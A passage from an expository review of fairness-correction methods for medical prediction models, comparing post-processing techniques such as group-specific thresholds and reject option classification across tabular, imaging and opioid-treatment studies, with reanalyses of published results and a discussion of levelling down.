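Dang and colleagues measured performance by balanced accuracy and by the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flagged patients who are ill. They measured fairness by the TPR gap and by the equalized odds difference, the average of the TPR and FPR gaps. The table shows the average change across the real datasets and the three model types.

| Method | TPR gap | Equalized odds difference | Predictive performance |
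|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Considerably smaller | Considerably smaller | Almost unchanged |
| Sensitivity-guided thresholds | Much smaller | Moderately smaller | Almost unchanged |
| GSTAR | Much smaller | Much smaller | Lower |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Much smaller | Much smaller | Clearly lower |
| Multiaccuracy boost | Moderately smaller | Much smaller | Much lower |
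| Calibrated equalized odds | Unchanged | Larger | Slightly lower |
| FACT | Larger | Larger | Much lower |

The F1 score fell with every method. Balanced accuracy fell with every method except reject option classification, which raised it by a negligible amount.

Balanced accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions when the outcome is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model finds 20 of them and raises 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it finds 30 and raises 90 false alarms. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.69 to 0.75, because the 80 extra false alarms are a small share of the 950 healthy patients. F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.35, because three quarters of the flags are now wrong. Any correction that lowers a threshold for a rare condition is likely to have a similar effect, and whether it counts as a loss depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

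Some of the advantage of reject option classification may come from a better threshold for everyone. Dang and colleagues ran the method with AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, which searches over both the main threshold and the width of the band. Among the settings that bring the gap within a tolerance, it keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The uncorrected models used a threshold of 0.5, which is often a poor choice for a rare condition. Comparing the method with an uncorrected model whose single threshold was chosen by the same search would separate the effect of the threshold from that of the band.

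Calibrated equalized odds probably failed because it doesn't act directly on the gap the study measured. It equalizes errors in the scores, while the TPR gap depends on which scores exceed the threshold. In the earlier example, the hospital had to record "20%", group A's average risk, for 59% of A's patients. If it flags everyone scored above 25%, it flags none of those patients, and A's TPR drops from 0.80 to 0.33, far below B's 0.70. If A's average risk had been above the threshold, the hospital would have flagged all of them and A's TPR would have risen. Either change can leave a wider TPR gap than before.

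FACT's results are harder to explain. Dang and colleagues describe its target as the TPR gap in one place and equalized odds in another, but both gaps widened on average, so it failed by either standard.

The study doesn't report the AUC. Balanced accuracy gives the same information about the yes/no decisions, but calibrated equalized odds and multiaccuracy boost also change the scores, and the study doesn't measure whether this worsens the ranking of patients.

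### Beating a random baseline

A loss of accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how little could have been lost to close the same gap. Dang and colleagues used a benchmark for this called Fairea, which Max Hort and colleagues published in 2021. It compares a correction with replacing the model's decisions at random. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) describes Fairea as replacing 10% of the decisions with another label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. If the replacement is always the same label, everyone has the same decision at 100%, so there is no gap but the predictions are useless.

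In the two-group example from the previous section, the uncorrected model has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and an equalized odds difference of 0.10. Replacing half of the decisions with "not flagged" halves the difference to 0.05 and lowers balanced accuracy to 0.625. Replacing all of them gives 0 and 0.50. The line through these points is the baseline, and a correction can end up in one of five regions:

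- Both fairness and performance improve (win-win).
- Fairness improves and performance falls, but by less than on the baseline (good trade-off).
- Fairness improves and performance falls by more than on the baseline (poor trade-off).
- Performance improves and fairness worsens (inverted trade-off).
- Both worsen (lose-lose).

The 2016 correction removed the whole difference in that example and left a balanced accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the baseline. It therefore counts as a good trade-off, although it was pure levelling down. Beating the baseline shows only that a correction is better than degrading predictions at random, which is a weak standard for use in a hospital.

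For medical data, Dang and colleagues added a stricter second line at 90% of the original performance, and they suggested that high-stakes uses may need a line close to 99%. In the example, the 2016 correction passes the 90% line, at 0.675, but fails the 99% line, at about 0.74.

The verdict also depends on the measures used. Lowering B's threshold until the TPRs match is a good trade-off if fairness is measured by the TPR gap, but a lose-lose if it is measured by the equalized odds difference, which rises from 0.10 to 0.17. Plain accuracy would give an absurd baseline, because flagging nobody is correct for 80% of these patients, while the model is correct for only 75%. Balanced accuracy and F1 avoid this problem.

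The researchers counted every combination of medical dataset, attribute, model type, performance measure and fairness measure as one case, then calculated how often each method cleared the two lines. Where the outcome was highly unbalanced and the disadvantaged group small, equalized odds post-processing and calibrated equalized odds had the highest shares of successful cases. This is surprising for calibrated equalized odds, given its poor average. But the only medical data in that category are the UK Biobank depression records, once with age and once with race as the attribute, so the finding could reflect something particular to that dataset.

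### Rare outcomes and small groups

Most methods reduce predictive performance more on the medical datasets than on the others. The clearest case is multiaccuracy boost, which severely reduces performance on medical data and brings only limited gains in fairness elsewhere. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to class imbalance, where one outcome is much more common than the other, which generally makes prediction harder.

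Small groups add a separate problem, because the correction has few ill patients to learn from. GSTAR has to estimate the whole distribution of scores from such data. It did better overall on medical data than on non-medical data, but it struggled when medical outcomes were highly unbalanced, particularly if the disadvantaged group was small. Dang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates of the distribution. Sensitivity-guided thresholds and reject option classification held up in the same conditions, possibly because they only have to set a threshold or a band.

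FACT and multiaccuracy boost lost so much performance on these data that the researchers think both methods may be unsuitable for such medical uses. The researchers suggest combining GSTAR with calibrated equalized odds, but they didn't test the combination.

The evidence on group size is weaker than the evidence on rare outcomes. Among the highly unbalanced medical cases, those with a small disadvantaged group all come from the depression data and those with a large one all come from the expenditure survey, so any difference between the two datasets could be mistaken for an effect of group size. The synthetic data don't have this problem, and there too, reject option classification and sensitivity-guided thresholds did well at every group size, while FACT, calibrated equalized odds and multiaccuracy boost mostly did badly.

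The ranking also depended on how hard the outcome was to predict. When people with and without the outcome were hard to tell apart, the uncorrected model had larger gaps, and reject option classification and sensitivity-guided thresholds gave the best results. GSTAR was best when the two were easy to tell apart. The type of model mattered less. XGBoost was fairer before correction and so had less to gain, but the correction methods behaved similarly on all three model types.

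In *Fairness Analysis in AI Algorithms in Healthcare*, Martini and Berton used a public stroke dataset to compare equalized odds post-processing with two versions of Fairlearn's threshold optimizer, one aiming for equal flag rates and the other for equalized odds. All three methods reduced bias by sex and by age but lowered accuracy and precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill. Equalized odds post-processing had the smallest performance loss, whereas Dang and colleagues found its loss to be among the larger ones.

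Class imbalance may account for some of this. Only 4.25% of the people in the stroke data had had a stroke. Before splitting the data for testing, Martini and Berton removed some of the people who had not had a stroke and generated artificial stroke cases until the two classes were equal. Their results therefore describe an unrealistic population in which half the people have had a stroke. The rebalancing also removed the class imbalance under which many corrections did worst in the larger comparison.

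Both studies tested their corrections on held-out records from the same datasets. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) found that fairness corrections often fail to carry over to data not used to fit them. A hospital that applies a correction to next year's patients, or copies a threshold from another hospital, should expect it to work less well than it did in cross-validation.

### Attributes that nobody corrected

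A correction for sex can change the gap between races, so Dang and colleagues also measured what happened to the attributes each correction ignored. Reject option classification widened the equalized odds difference for another attribute in 36% of cases, and sensitivity-guided thresholds did so in 18%, the two highest shares. The TPR gap for another attribute widened less often, in 11% of cases with reject option classification and 10% with GSTAR. The methods with the best balance of fairness and performance were among those most likely to widen gaps for other attributes. Significant widening was more common in the medical datasets.

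A lower threshold for women helps only women whose scores lie between the new threshold and the old one. If most of them are White, the model detects illness in more White patients but few others, and a race gap can open or widen. Reject option classification also removes flags from men in its band. If many of those men are not White, the race gap grows further, because White women gain flags while men of other races lose them.

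This side effect is most likely when people who are disadvantaged on one attribute tend to be advantaged on another. Such inverse relationships were more common in the medical data. To check whether they were linked to the side effects, Dang and colleagues correlated the strength of the relationship between two attributes with the share of cases in which the ignored attribute got worse. The correlation was −0.71 for sensitivity-guided thresholds (p = 0.007), −0.52 for reject option classification (p = 0.07) and −0.47 for GSTAR (p = 0.10). The strong negative correlation for sensitivity-guided thresholds seems to mean that the method's side effects grew as the attributes became more inversely related. Dang and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that the method may be the best at limiting this kind of harm. With only about a dozen pairs of attributes, neither interpretation is secure.

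Equalized odds post-processing, FACT and multiaccuracy boost generally narrowed the gaps for attributes they ignored, even though FACT had widened the gaps it was supposed to close. This is likely in part because these methods also greatly reduced predictive performance. Randomly degrading a model's decisions, as Fairea does, shrinks every gap at once, because decisions that depend less on the score also reflect less of the score's differences between groups. A narrower race gap after a correction for sex may therefore mean only that the model has become less useful for everyone.

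## Breast biopsy images: gaps that did not reliably close

Dang and colleagues worked with tables of patient data. Soltan and Washington had less success in an earlier test on medical images, *Challenges in Reducing Bias Using Post-Processing Fairness for Breast Cancer Stage Classification* (2024). They applied the equalized odds and equal opportunity corrections to models that classify breast biopsy slides and found no consistent reduction in the gaps between White and non-White patients. The test was very small, and its main results table seems to contain an error that affects the conclusion.

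### A test on 41 patients

The data came from 1,000 biopsies of 842 patients, and over 70% of it was from White patients. For their main test, Soltan and Washington trained eight image models to tell advanced cancer (stage 3 or 4) from no cancer. Only 410 biopsies fell into either category, which left 41 patients for testing, nine of them non-White. No race other than White had enough patients to analyze separately, so the researchers combined all non-White patients into one group.

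Loss, a measure of total error, rose for seven of the eight models under the equalized odds correction and for five under equal opportunity. Some gaps widened, including ResNet50's false positive rate gap, which rose from about 0.002 to 0.105 under equalized odds.

The published figures may contain errors. ResNet18 and EfficientNet have the same loss to four decimal places before correction, and again after equalized odds, although their predictions differ. This looks like a copying error. Five models also have a TPR equal to their FPR for White patients before correction, which would mean they did no better than chance for that group.

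Two columns of the table are almost certainly swapped. Each rate is a whole number of images divided by a total, so the decimals reveal the totals. White patients had 267 images with cancer and 45 without, and non-White patients had 27 and 28. These add up to 367, the size of the test set. But every figure in the column for TPR before correction is a fraction of 45 or 28, the numbers of images without cancer. Every figure for FPR after the equal opportunity correction is a fraction of 267 or 27. Exchanging the two columns gives these rates, with White patients first and non-White patients second:

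| Model | TPR before | TPR, equalized odds | TPR, equal opportunity | FPR before | FPR, equalized odds | FPR, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.78, 0.96 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.68 |
| ResNet50 | 0.67, 0.96 | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| ResNet152 | 0.87, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.82 |
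| Wide ResNet101 | 0.37, 0.00 | 0.64, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.44, 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.57 |
| VGG | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.68 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| EfficientNet | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.71 |
| RegNet | 0.82, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.36 | 0.51, 0.50 |

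On this reading, both corrections narrowed the TPR gap in all eight models. Equalized odds also narrowed the FPR gap in six models but widened it in ResNet50 and VGG. The corrections therefore did more of what they were designed to do than the paper concludes.

In five models, non-White patients had the higher TPR to begin with, and the corrections lowered it. This levelling down affected the group that the researchers hoped to help. ResNet50 flagged 26 of the 27 cancer images from non-White patients before the equalized odds correction and 17 afterwards, while White patients' results did not change.

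The widened gaps in false positive rate may be due to chance. ResNet50's gap of 0.105 amounts to three images out of 28, and the equalized odds correction makes some of its decisions at random.

The models were also poor. Before correction, their balanced accuracy for White patients ranged from 0.47 to 0.58; guessing gives 0.50. Wide ResNet101, the only model whose loss fell under equalized odds, had been worse than guessing, and the equal opportunity correction reversed its decisions for White patients. Results from models this weak are little evidence of how post-processing would affect a good one.

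Soltan and Washington also tried a version with three classes: stage 0, stages 1 and 2, and stages 3 and 4. Before correction, RegNet correctly classified 94% of the stage 0 images from non-White patients and 50% of those from White patients. After correction, it correctly classified 20% in both groups, because it now assigned most images to stages 1 and 2. The researchers hesitated to draw conclusions from this version because the models had performed badly before correction.

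### Corrections tuned on few patients

A small test set makes a gap hard to measure. Suppose a model's TPR is 0.80 in both groups, and a hospital has records of 50 ill patients from one group and 500 from the other. The standard error of the TPR gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.059,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 percentage points. A measured gap of zero is then compatible with a true gap of up to 12 points in either direction. A hospital that accepts a model only if the gap is under 5 points could not confirm that this one qualifies.

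Even with unlimited patients in the larger group, the margin would still be 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 270 ill patients in the smaller group and 2,700 in the larger.

Tuning a correction on the same records adds a second error. Suppose the hospital sets the smaller group's threshold so that the model catches exactly 40 of the 50 known cases, a TPR of 0.80. A different 50 patients would have led to a slightly different threshold, so the true TPR at this threshold could easily be 0.75 or 0.85. Next year's 50 cases will add their own sampling error. If the hospital tunes both groups this way and nothing else changes, next year's measured gap will be at least 5 points more than half the time.

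With more than two groups, researchers often report the difference between the best and the worst. This figure can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap even when all groups have equal rates. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, estimated this effect by resampling the test patients 1,000 times. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large dataset from a Boston hospital, the median AUC gap between races was 0.060 across 117 models, and chance alone would have given 0.046. None of the 117 gaps was statistically significant. They could still have missed a real gap of a few points, because a typical model's gap had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

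Several images from one patient add less information than the same number of images from different patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found that treating every image as independent understates the gap expected by chance, and that the correct figure was about 1.4 times as large for the TPR and 2.1 times as large for the FPR. Soltan and Washington's test set had about nine images per patient, so its rates are less certain than they would be with 367 images from different patients.

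Expert labels are expensive, but unlabeled images can make up for some of the shortage. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes an audit of a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Adding 64,740 unlabeled images to 500 labeled ones reduced the variance of the estimated TPR gap between men and women by 61%, about as much as having two and a half times as many labels would.

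### A new hospital, scanner or year

Even a correction tuned on many patients can fail if the patients or the equipment later change, because a group-specific threshold compensates for a difference in scores between groups at one place and time. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and ill patients in group B score 0.3 standard deviations lower than those in group A. Lowering B's threshold by the same amount gives both groups a TPR of 0.80. At a second hospital with a different scanner, ill patients in the two groups score alike. The same thresholds now give A a TPR of 0.80 and B a TPR of 0.87, a gap that wouldn't exist without the correction.

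*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports that both a model and a correction failed to carry over to new settings. The model identified skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points among patients from 17 sites in two US states, but by 12.86 points among 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions, and their images also differed, so no single adjustment would have repaired the model.

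Schrouff and colleagues fitted an equalized odds correction to a model that predicts long stays in intensive care. The model used health records rather than images, but the test is one of the few that follow a post-processing correction to new patients. The correction reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general intensive care units where they fitted it. In the same hospital's cardiac units, the gap was 11.4 points with the correction and about 7 without it.

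The uncorrected model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A correction that helped them in the general units probably gave them an advantage they didn't need in the cardiac units.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested the same question on a much larger scale, though only with methods that act during training. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, and tested them on five other chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but small gaps did not carry over as reliably. In five of 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more,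 the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related.

One of their models looked for X-rays with no abnormality, so its false positives were ill patients it called healthy. On CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, the gap in false positive rate between men and women was 0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR it was 3.2 points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. Models whose internal features held the least information about patients' demographics tended to have the smallest gaps at new sites, and a hospital can't change those features by moving thresholds.

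Overall error rates shift too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that the reviewed models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly leave unflagged) on data from outside the original hospital, while their TPR mostly stayed above 85%. A threshold that produced a tolerable number of false alarms at the first hospital may therefore produce many more at the second.

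Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined their chest X-ray datasets, the median FPR gap between races was 0.21, compared with 0.12 within the Boston hospital and 0.06 within Stanford. All of the Hispanic patients in the combined test set came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of the apparent race gap was a difference between hospitals. Race-specific thresholds tuned on the combined data would have partly corrected for that difference instead of for race.

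*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends a new audit whenever a model moves to a new setting, for example from a children's hospital to a general one. It adds that the new hospital will usually lack the expert labels the audit needs. The same reasoning applies to a change of scanner or the passage of time, although the studies above compared places and hospital units rather than years.

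### What larger imaging studies found

Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, ran a more substantial test of the 2016 correction on images, repeating each experiment on 20 random splits of MIMIC-CXR. For pneumonia, the uncorrected model's true positive rate differed by 0.14 between White and Hispanic patients. The equalized odds correction reduced the average difference to about zero and lowered balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.70. The results varied by about 0.06 from split to split, so a single hospital could still have ended up with a noticeable gap. The researchers had only about 1,000 images for tuning the pneumonia correction.

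Reject option classification did worse than in the later comparison by Dang and colleagues. It halved the pneumonia gap to 0.07 but lowered balanced accuracy to 0.65. For another finding, a widened space between the lungs, it left the TPR gap between men and women unchanged at 0.05. The method may have done worse because Marcinkevičs and colleagues had already chosen the uncorrected model's threshold to maximize balanced accuracy, so it could not gain from a better overall threshold.

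The performance loss from the equalized odds correction also depended on the data. On intensive care records, the correction lowered balanced accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.57 while closing TPR gaps of 0.05 to 0.11.

Earlier methods that act during training did not clearly do better. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found that training methods reached equalized odds only by worsening performance for every group, and left post-processing to future work. More recent training methods lose less performance. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, cut a combined measure of TPR and FPR disparity between races on MIMIC-CXR by about half, from 0.32 to 0.17, where 0 means equal rates. The AUC fell by only 0.007.

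Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest that chest X-rays are a favorable case for adjusting thresholds. They trained 117 chest X-ray models on features from nine existing image networks and gave each model a single threshold for all patients. Within a hospital, no model had a significant AUC gap between races, but the FPR gap was significant in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The group with the lowest FPR also tended to have the lowest TPR. One would expect this pattern if the groups had similar ROC curves but one group's scores ran lower, in which case separate thresholds could close both gaps with little loss of performance. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test such a correction, but they mention earlier work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by using different thresholds for different X-ray views, which does not require the patient's race.

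For rare findings, lower thresholds help the worst-served patients but produce many more alerts. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) left a chest X-ray model's scores unchanged and reset the thresholds for rare findings. For each finding, they used the same threshold for all groups, choosing the one that gave the worst-served group its highest TPR, provided at least 5% of the flags were correct.

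On 1,500 images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, the model missed 27% of rare findings, down from 47%, but its flags for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. When Pham and colleagues required 10% of flags to be correct, the model missed 31% and raised 18.2 flags per 100. In the worst-served age group, the missed share fell from 63% to 13%, but the 95% interval for the 13% ran from 0% to 50%. Each rare finding had only 3 to 19 positive cases, and 69% of the test images had no recorded age.

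The gains were smaller on the 78,946 test images from MIMIC-CXR. The share of rare findings missed fell from 87% to 74%, while flags for them tripled from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays. In the worst-served racial group, the model still missed 88% of rare findings. Its scores ranked these cases too poorly for any reasonable threshold to find most of them.

Recent work on skin images reports better results for post-processing. Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, combined predictions from skin photographs with clinical data in three datasets. They compared methods that act before, during and after training, and reported that post-processing was consistently effective. Their best-ranked model on one dataset had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, with a gap in flag rates of 0.005 between the sexes and 0.058 between skin types. Flag rates count every patient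 the model flags, with or without cancer, so two groups with equal flag rates can still have very different TPRs, especially if skin cancer is more common in one of them.

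## Opioid treatment dropout: smaller gaps, often with more errors

Sample size is less of a concern in a study of opioid addiction treatment that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. They used records of 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes from 2015 to 2019 whose treatment plans included methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone, which reduce overdose deaths. Group-specific thresholds nearly closed the race gap in false positive rates for three of four types of model, but often by raising the rate for one group, and sometimes for both.

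### Predicting who will leave treatment

The models used 25 facts recorded at admission, such as age, race, employment, region and the drugs a patient took. Wang and colleagues trained them to predict dropout, which ended 54% of treatment episodes, and separately to predict retention beyond 180 days, which happened in 39%. A clinic that can't follow up with everyone could use a dropout flag to decide who gets reminders, counseling or help with transport.

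Dropout here includes only patients who stopped coming, and excludes those whom the clinic expelled, who went to jail or who died. Flagging one of the excluded patients counts as a false positive, though extra support might have helped them too.

None of the models predicted either outcome well. The AUC for dropout ranged from 0.66 for logistic regression to 0.69 for boosted trees, with a neural network and a random forest in between. The AUC for retention ranged from 0.66 to 0.68.

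With a single threshold for everyone, the boosted trees wrongly flagged 57% of the Black patients who did not drop out, compared with 30% of the White patients who did not. Across the four models, the FPR gap was 25 to 30 percentage points. The TPR gap was 22 to 25 points in the same direction, so the models also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did drop out.

Part of the reason is probably that 60% of Black patients' episodes ended in dropout, compared with 53% of White patients'. A weak model scores most patients close to the average for people like them, so a modest difference in average risk can put many more people from one group above the threshold. The models ranked patients about equally well within each race. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.67 for Black patients and 0.69 for White patients, close enough for separate thresholds to work well.

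Race was also one of the 25 inputs. When Wang and colleagues removed it and retrained the boosted trees, the FPR gap fell from 27 points to 16 and the AUC stayed at 0.69. The rest of the gap probably remained because other inputs carry some of the same information. Removing race was an easy improvement for anyone able to retrain the model.

### Three corrections compared

Wang and colleagues compared group-specific thresholds with two methods that act before or during training. Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, so that race and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Using the rates in the whole dataset, a Black patient who dropped out would count as 0.90 of a record, and a Black patient who didn't would count as 1.15. Constrained training retrains the model many times, each time changing the weights to shrink the remaining gap, and the final predictor is a random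 mixture of the resulting models. This method needs a model that handles weighted records reliably, so Wang and colleagues did not use it on the neural network.

Each cell below gives the race gap in FPR, in percentage points, and then the model's accuracy, both averaged over ten runs.

| Outcome and model | No correction | Group-specific thresholds | Reweighing | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
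| Dropout, logistic regression | 29.7; 61.0% | 0.6; 60.3% | 1.4; 60.6% | 1.1; 61.0% |
| Dropout, random forest | 25.3; 62.3% | 3.1; 62.4% | 4.5; 62.2% | 4.9; 63.2% |
| Dropout, boosted trees | 26.8; 62.6% | 1.4; 62.4% | 3.2; 62.5% | 4.5; 63.4% |
| Dropout, neural network | 28.3; 60.7% | 19.9; 61.6% | 4.3; 61.9% | not tested |
| Retention, logistic regression | 13.5; 64.3% | 0.5; 60.9% | 1.4; 64.2% | 1.2; 64.2% |
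| Retention, random forest | 13.8; 65.5% | 1.3; 61.8% | 5.7; 65.4% | 0.4; 65.4% |
| Retention, boosted trees | 15.0; 65.9% | 0.5; 62.6% | 5.0; 65.8% | 0.8; 65.7% |
| Retention, neural network | 14.1; 64.7% | 14.9; 61.9% | 5.0; 65.2% | not tested |

For dropout, the threshold method left the smallest gap in every model except the neural network and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. For retention, it lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 3.8 points, while the other two methods lowered it by at most 0.2. Correcting for age reduced accuracy even more. Logistic regression's accuracy on retention fell from 64% to 57%, below the 61% achieved by predicting that nobody stays past 180 days.

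Much of this loss seems to come from changing the overall threshold. Before the race correction, logistic regression identified 25% of the White patients who stayed and 46% of the Black patients who stayed. Afterwards it identified 61% of both, but it also wrongly predicted that 39% of early leavers in each group would stay. Because most patients leave early, total errors rose, even though balanced accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.61 among White patients and stayed at about 0.61 among Black patients. A search for the best balanced accuracy would make this change, but Wang and colleagues don't specify which error measure their search minimized. Plain accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from equalizing error rates and how much from changing the overall threshold.

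### The neural network result

After threshold correction, the neural network's FPR for dropout still had a race gap of 19.9 points, and the race gap for retention did not shrink. The FPR gap between age groups for retention fell from about 39 points to 37, with the earlier figure estimated from the published ratio between the groups' rates. The appendix gives identical uncorrected rates for the two younger age groups, which is probably a copying error.

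Wang and colleagues suggest that neural networks tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves thresholds little room to change the error rates. They don't show the distribution of the scores, and there are reasons to doubt this explanation.

How well a threshold can separate patients depends only on the order of their scores. If most scores lie between 0.98 and 0.99, a threshold of 0.985 can separate them as well as a threshold of 0.5 separates scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Clustering is an obstacle only if many patients have exactly the same score, and even then the correction can choose among them at random. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the model output only yes or no, the most extreme clustering possible, and the 2016 correction still closed both gaps.

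The variation in the network's results also suggests that many of its scores were near the middle of the range. Its AUC barely changed over the ten runs, but its uncorrected FPR for White patients had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with 0.3 for logistic regression. If nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, small differences between runs would move few patients across the threshold.

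The published figures for the corrected network are also inconsistent. A group's TPR, FPR and outcome rate determine its accuracy, and for the other three models, the race-corrected accuracy in the appendix matches the accuracy calculated from these rates to within about 0.1 points. For the neural network on retention, the corrected error rates imply an accuracy of 65.3%, slightly above the 64.7% before correction, but the appendix gives 61.9%, close to the other corrected models. Wang and colleagues may have calculated the accuracy from the corrected decisions and the error rates from decisions closer to the original ones. In that case, the correction may have worked better than the paper reports.

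The neural network result is therefore weak evidence that the effect of post-processing depends on the type of model. Dang and colleagues, who also tested a neural network, found little difference between model types.

### Where the errors went

The next table shows error rates by race, in percent, before and after applying group-specific thresholds. For retention, a false positive is a patient who is predicted to stay but leaves within 180 days. A clinic that relied on the prediction might withhold help from someone who needed it.

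| Outcome and model | FPR, White | FPR, Black | TPR, White | TPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, logistic regression | 35 → 57 | 65 → 57 | 57 → 75 | 82 → 75 |
| Dropout, random forest | 28 → 37 | 54 → 40 | 54 → 62 | 76 → 61 |
| Dropout, boosted trees | 30 → 37 | 57 → 38 | 56 → 62 | 79 → 62 |
| Dropout, neural network | 29 → 47 | 57 → 67 | 51 → 71 | 75 → 86 |
| Retention, logistic regression | 11 → 39 | 25 → 39 | 25 → 61 | 46 → 61 |
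| Retention, random forest | 11 → 40 | 25 → 42 | 28 → 65 | 50 → 66 |
| Retention, boosted trees | 12 → 37 | 27 → 38 | 29 → 62 | 53 → 63 |
| Retention, neural network | 13 → 14 | 27 → 28 | 29 → 32 | 50 → 53 |

In three of the dropout models, the FPR gap closed partly because White patients received more false alarms. With logistic regression, this accounted for most of the change, as White patients' FPR rose by 22 points and Black patients' fell by 8. In all the retention models, the FPR rose for both races. Wherever both races' FPRs rose, their TPRs rose too, as they do whenever a threshold falls, so these figures don't support Wang and colleagues' statement that thresholds often worsened both the FPR and the TPR for every group.

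With the boosted trees, the correction missed 102 more dropouts per 1,000 Black patients and raised 74 fewer false alarms. Per 1,000 White patients, it found 35 more dropouts and raised 33 more false alarms. If a flag brings a phone call and help with transport, missing a dropout is surely worse than a false alarm, so the correction helped White patients and hurt Black patients. If a flag leads to more frequent supervised dosing, or makes staff expect the patient to fail, false alarms matter more and the correction may have helped Black patients. Wang and colleagues mention both kinds of use, and we can't tell from the figures alone which group the original model served better.

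The age correction for logistic regression lowered the TPR for dropout in every age group, from 62% to 56% for patients aged 18 to 24, from 60% to 56% for those aged 25 to 54, and from 74% to 55% for the oldest group. False alarms also became less common at every age, but the TPR gap closed only through levelling down, because the model found fewer dropouts in every group.

### The case against levelling down

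Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain why fairness methods tend to produce this result in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR) but doesn't specify the rate, so it can be 90% in both groups or 10% in both. Researchers usually choose the rate that gives the highest accuracy. The most accurate solution resembles reject option classification. It flags more uncertain patients in the group with the lower TPR and fewer in the other group. Raising the lower TPR to match the higher one would mean reversing decisions made with higher confidence, which would reduce accuracy further.

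Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical lung cancer model that misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. A hospital can flag more Black patients until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap in true positive rates remains, the hospital can close it only by flagging fewer White patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this last step because it makes the model miss more cancers among White patients without helping any Black patients.

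The objection applies directly to group-specific thresholds because each group's threshold can be set independently. In the opioid data, flagging more White patients did not require flagging fewer Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can damage relations between groups. They cite Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Everyone had equal access after that, but Black residents gained nothing and the closure expressed contempt for them. The argument is weaker for a risk score because patients rarely know when a hospital changes a threshold, but the harm could matter if they found out.

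If a paper reports only the gap before and after correction, readers can't tell which groups did worse. The opioid study reports every group's rates, so readers can see that Black patients' true positive rate for dropout fell by 17 points with the boosted trees.

Levelling down also happens outside laboratories. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs.

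### Replies to the objection

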